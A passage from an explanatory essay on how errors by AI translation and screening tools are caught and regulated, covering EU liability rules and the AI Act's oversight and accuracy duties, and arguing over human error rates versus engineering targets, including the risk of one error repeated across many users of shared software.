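| Reporting of failures | Later cancers counted | Published decisions | Mandatory accident reports | Feedback button |

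The app's chat history can help an expert later see what went wrong, but it often doesn't show exactly which model version produced an answer. The feedback button depends on users noticing errors, while staff in a screening programme can identify some missed cancers from hospital records without relying on the patient to suspect anything.

Terms of use commonly warn that answers may be wrong and leave users to check them. A lawyer can reasonably accept this for a legal answer, but someone who doesn't read Somali can't check a Somali translation.

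A revised EU product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software can then claim compensation without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although courts can ease this burden in technically complex cases.

The AI products with the most safeguards tend to be specialized ones for experts, while people who can't judge the output at all often use those with the fewest. For example, regulators in Europe and the United States have cleared Transpara, which analyzes mammograms, and independent researchers have tested it in a large trial. Its direct users are radiologists, who also read the images themselves and could do so without it.

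### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make several of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses, including some in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It also classes AI as high-risk in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Like ISO 17100, and unlike the aviation rules, the article sets no maximum error rate.

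Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it. Organizations that use such a system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

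Awareness of automation bias does little for a supervisor who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error, so the requirement for competence matters more. The Act's closest equivalent to double reading is its rule on identifying people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

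These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). For AI in regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply. Those standards may define appropriate accuracy more precisely. Employers already have a duty to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems. A hospital could meet this duty by teaching nurses how translation software fails and when to call an interpreter.

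Many everyday uses will probably remain outside the high-risk rules. A general translation app does not become high-risk just because a nurse uses it to translate a leaflet, and a private lawyer's chatbot is not on the high-risk list. The list does include some systems that help authorities decide asylum claims or help judges interpret the law.

### The human error rate or an engineering target

An engineering target such as one error in a billion can seem absurd for work that people do badly. A single nurse missed a third of the errors in the simulation, and two radiologists missed almost a fifth of the known cancers in the Dutch programme, but nobody proposes closing hospitals over these error rates. On this view, a hospital should use AI as soon as it makes fewer serious errors than the people who now do the work, because every month of delay leaves patients with the worse option.

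MASAI supports this argument. It compared AI-supported screening with the existing service, and AI-supported screening did at least as well with much less work. If the researchers had demanded proof of near perfection, they could never have begun the trial, and radiologists would have gone on reading every mammogram twice. MASAI also compared complete procedures, including the radiologists. A test of the software alone would have left out the mistakes people make when they use it.

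However, the human error rate is a poor target where people do badly. In Seattle, 59% of the professionals' Chinese leaflets contained an impactful error, so software with a rate of 58% would beat that standard and still be very unreliable. Aviation regulators also started from the existing accident rate, but then asked for a fourfold improvement. The same approach would set a limit of about 15% for Chinese leaflets and 3% for Spanish ones, where the professionals' rate was 12%. About 100 Spanish leaflets without an impactful error would be enough to show that software met the 3% limit.

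Critics of the human benchmark also point out that equal error rates can hide different risks. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each need to translate the same new sentence about feeding tubes for a leaflet. If each hires its own translator, and each translator independently has a 1% chance of getting the sentence wrong, about ten hospitals will have a wrong leaflet, and there is almost no chance that more than 25 will. If all 1,000 use the same program, which also has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, there is a 1% chance that every leaflet is wrong and a 99% chance that none is. The average is ten wrong leaflets in both cases.

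A thousand simultaneous errors can do more harm than the average error rate suggests. If only ten hospitals have a wrong leaflet, they may learn of the mistake when a parent compares advice with a family from another hospital. If every hospital has the same wrong leaflet, the comparison will seem to confirm the advice. Checking with a second AI system may also fail to reveal the mistake, since models share many of their errors. Emergency departments could probably treat a few more children than usual, but not hundreds more in the same week.

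Human errors also overlap. The nurses and radiologists missed many of the same things as their colleagues, and translators who share a faulty glossary will repeat its mistakes. But an error in a shared program is easier to correct once someone finds it, because the program's maker can fix it everywhere at once, whereas 1,000 translators would each have to learn of it separately. The harm from a shared error therefore depends largely on how soon it reaches someone who can recognize it.

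Hospitals can reduce this risk by trying a new version of the software on 1% of leaflets while bilingual reviewers check them, and keeping the old version for the rest. In the example, a wrong sentence would then reach ten hospitals before the reviewers could catch it, about as many as with separate human translators. If nobody at those ten hospitals reads the language, the gradual release only delays the error's spread to the other 990.
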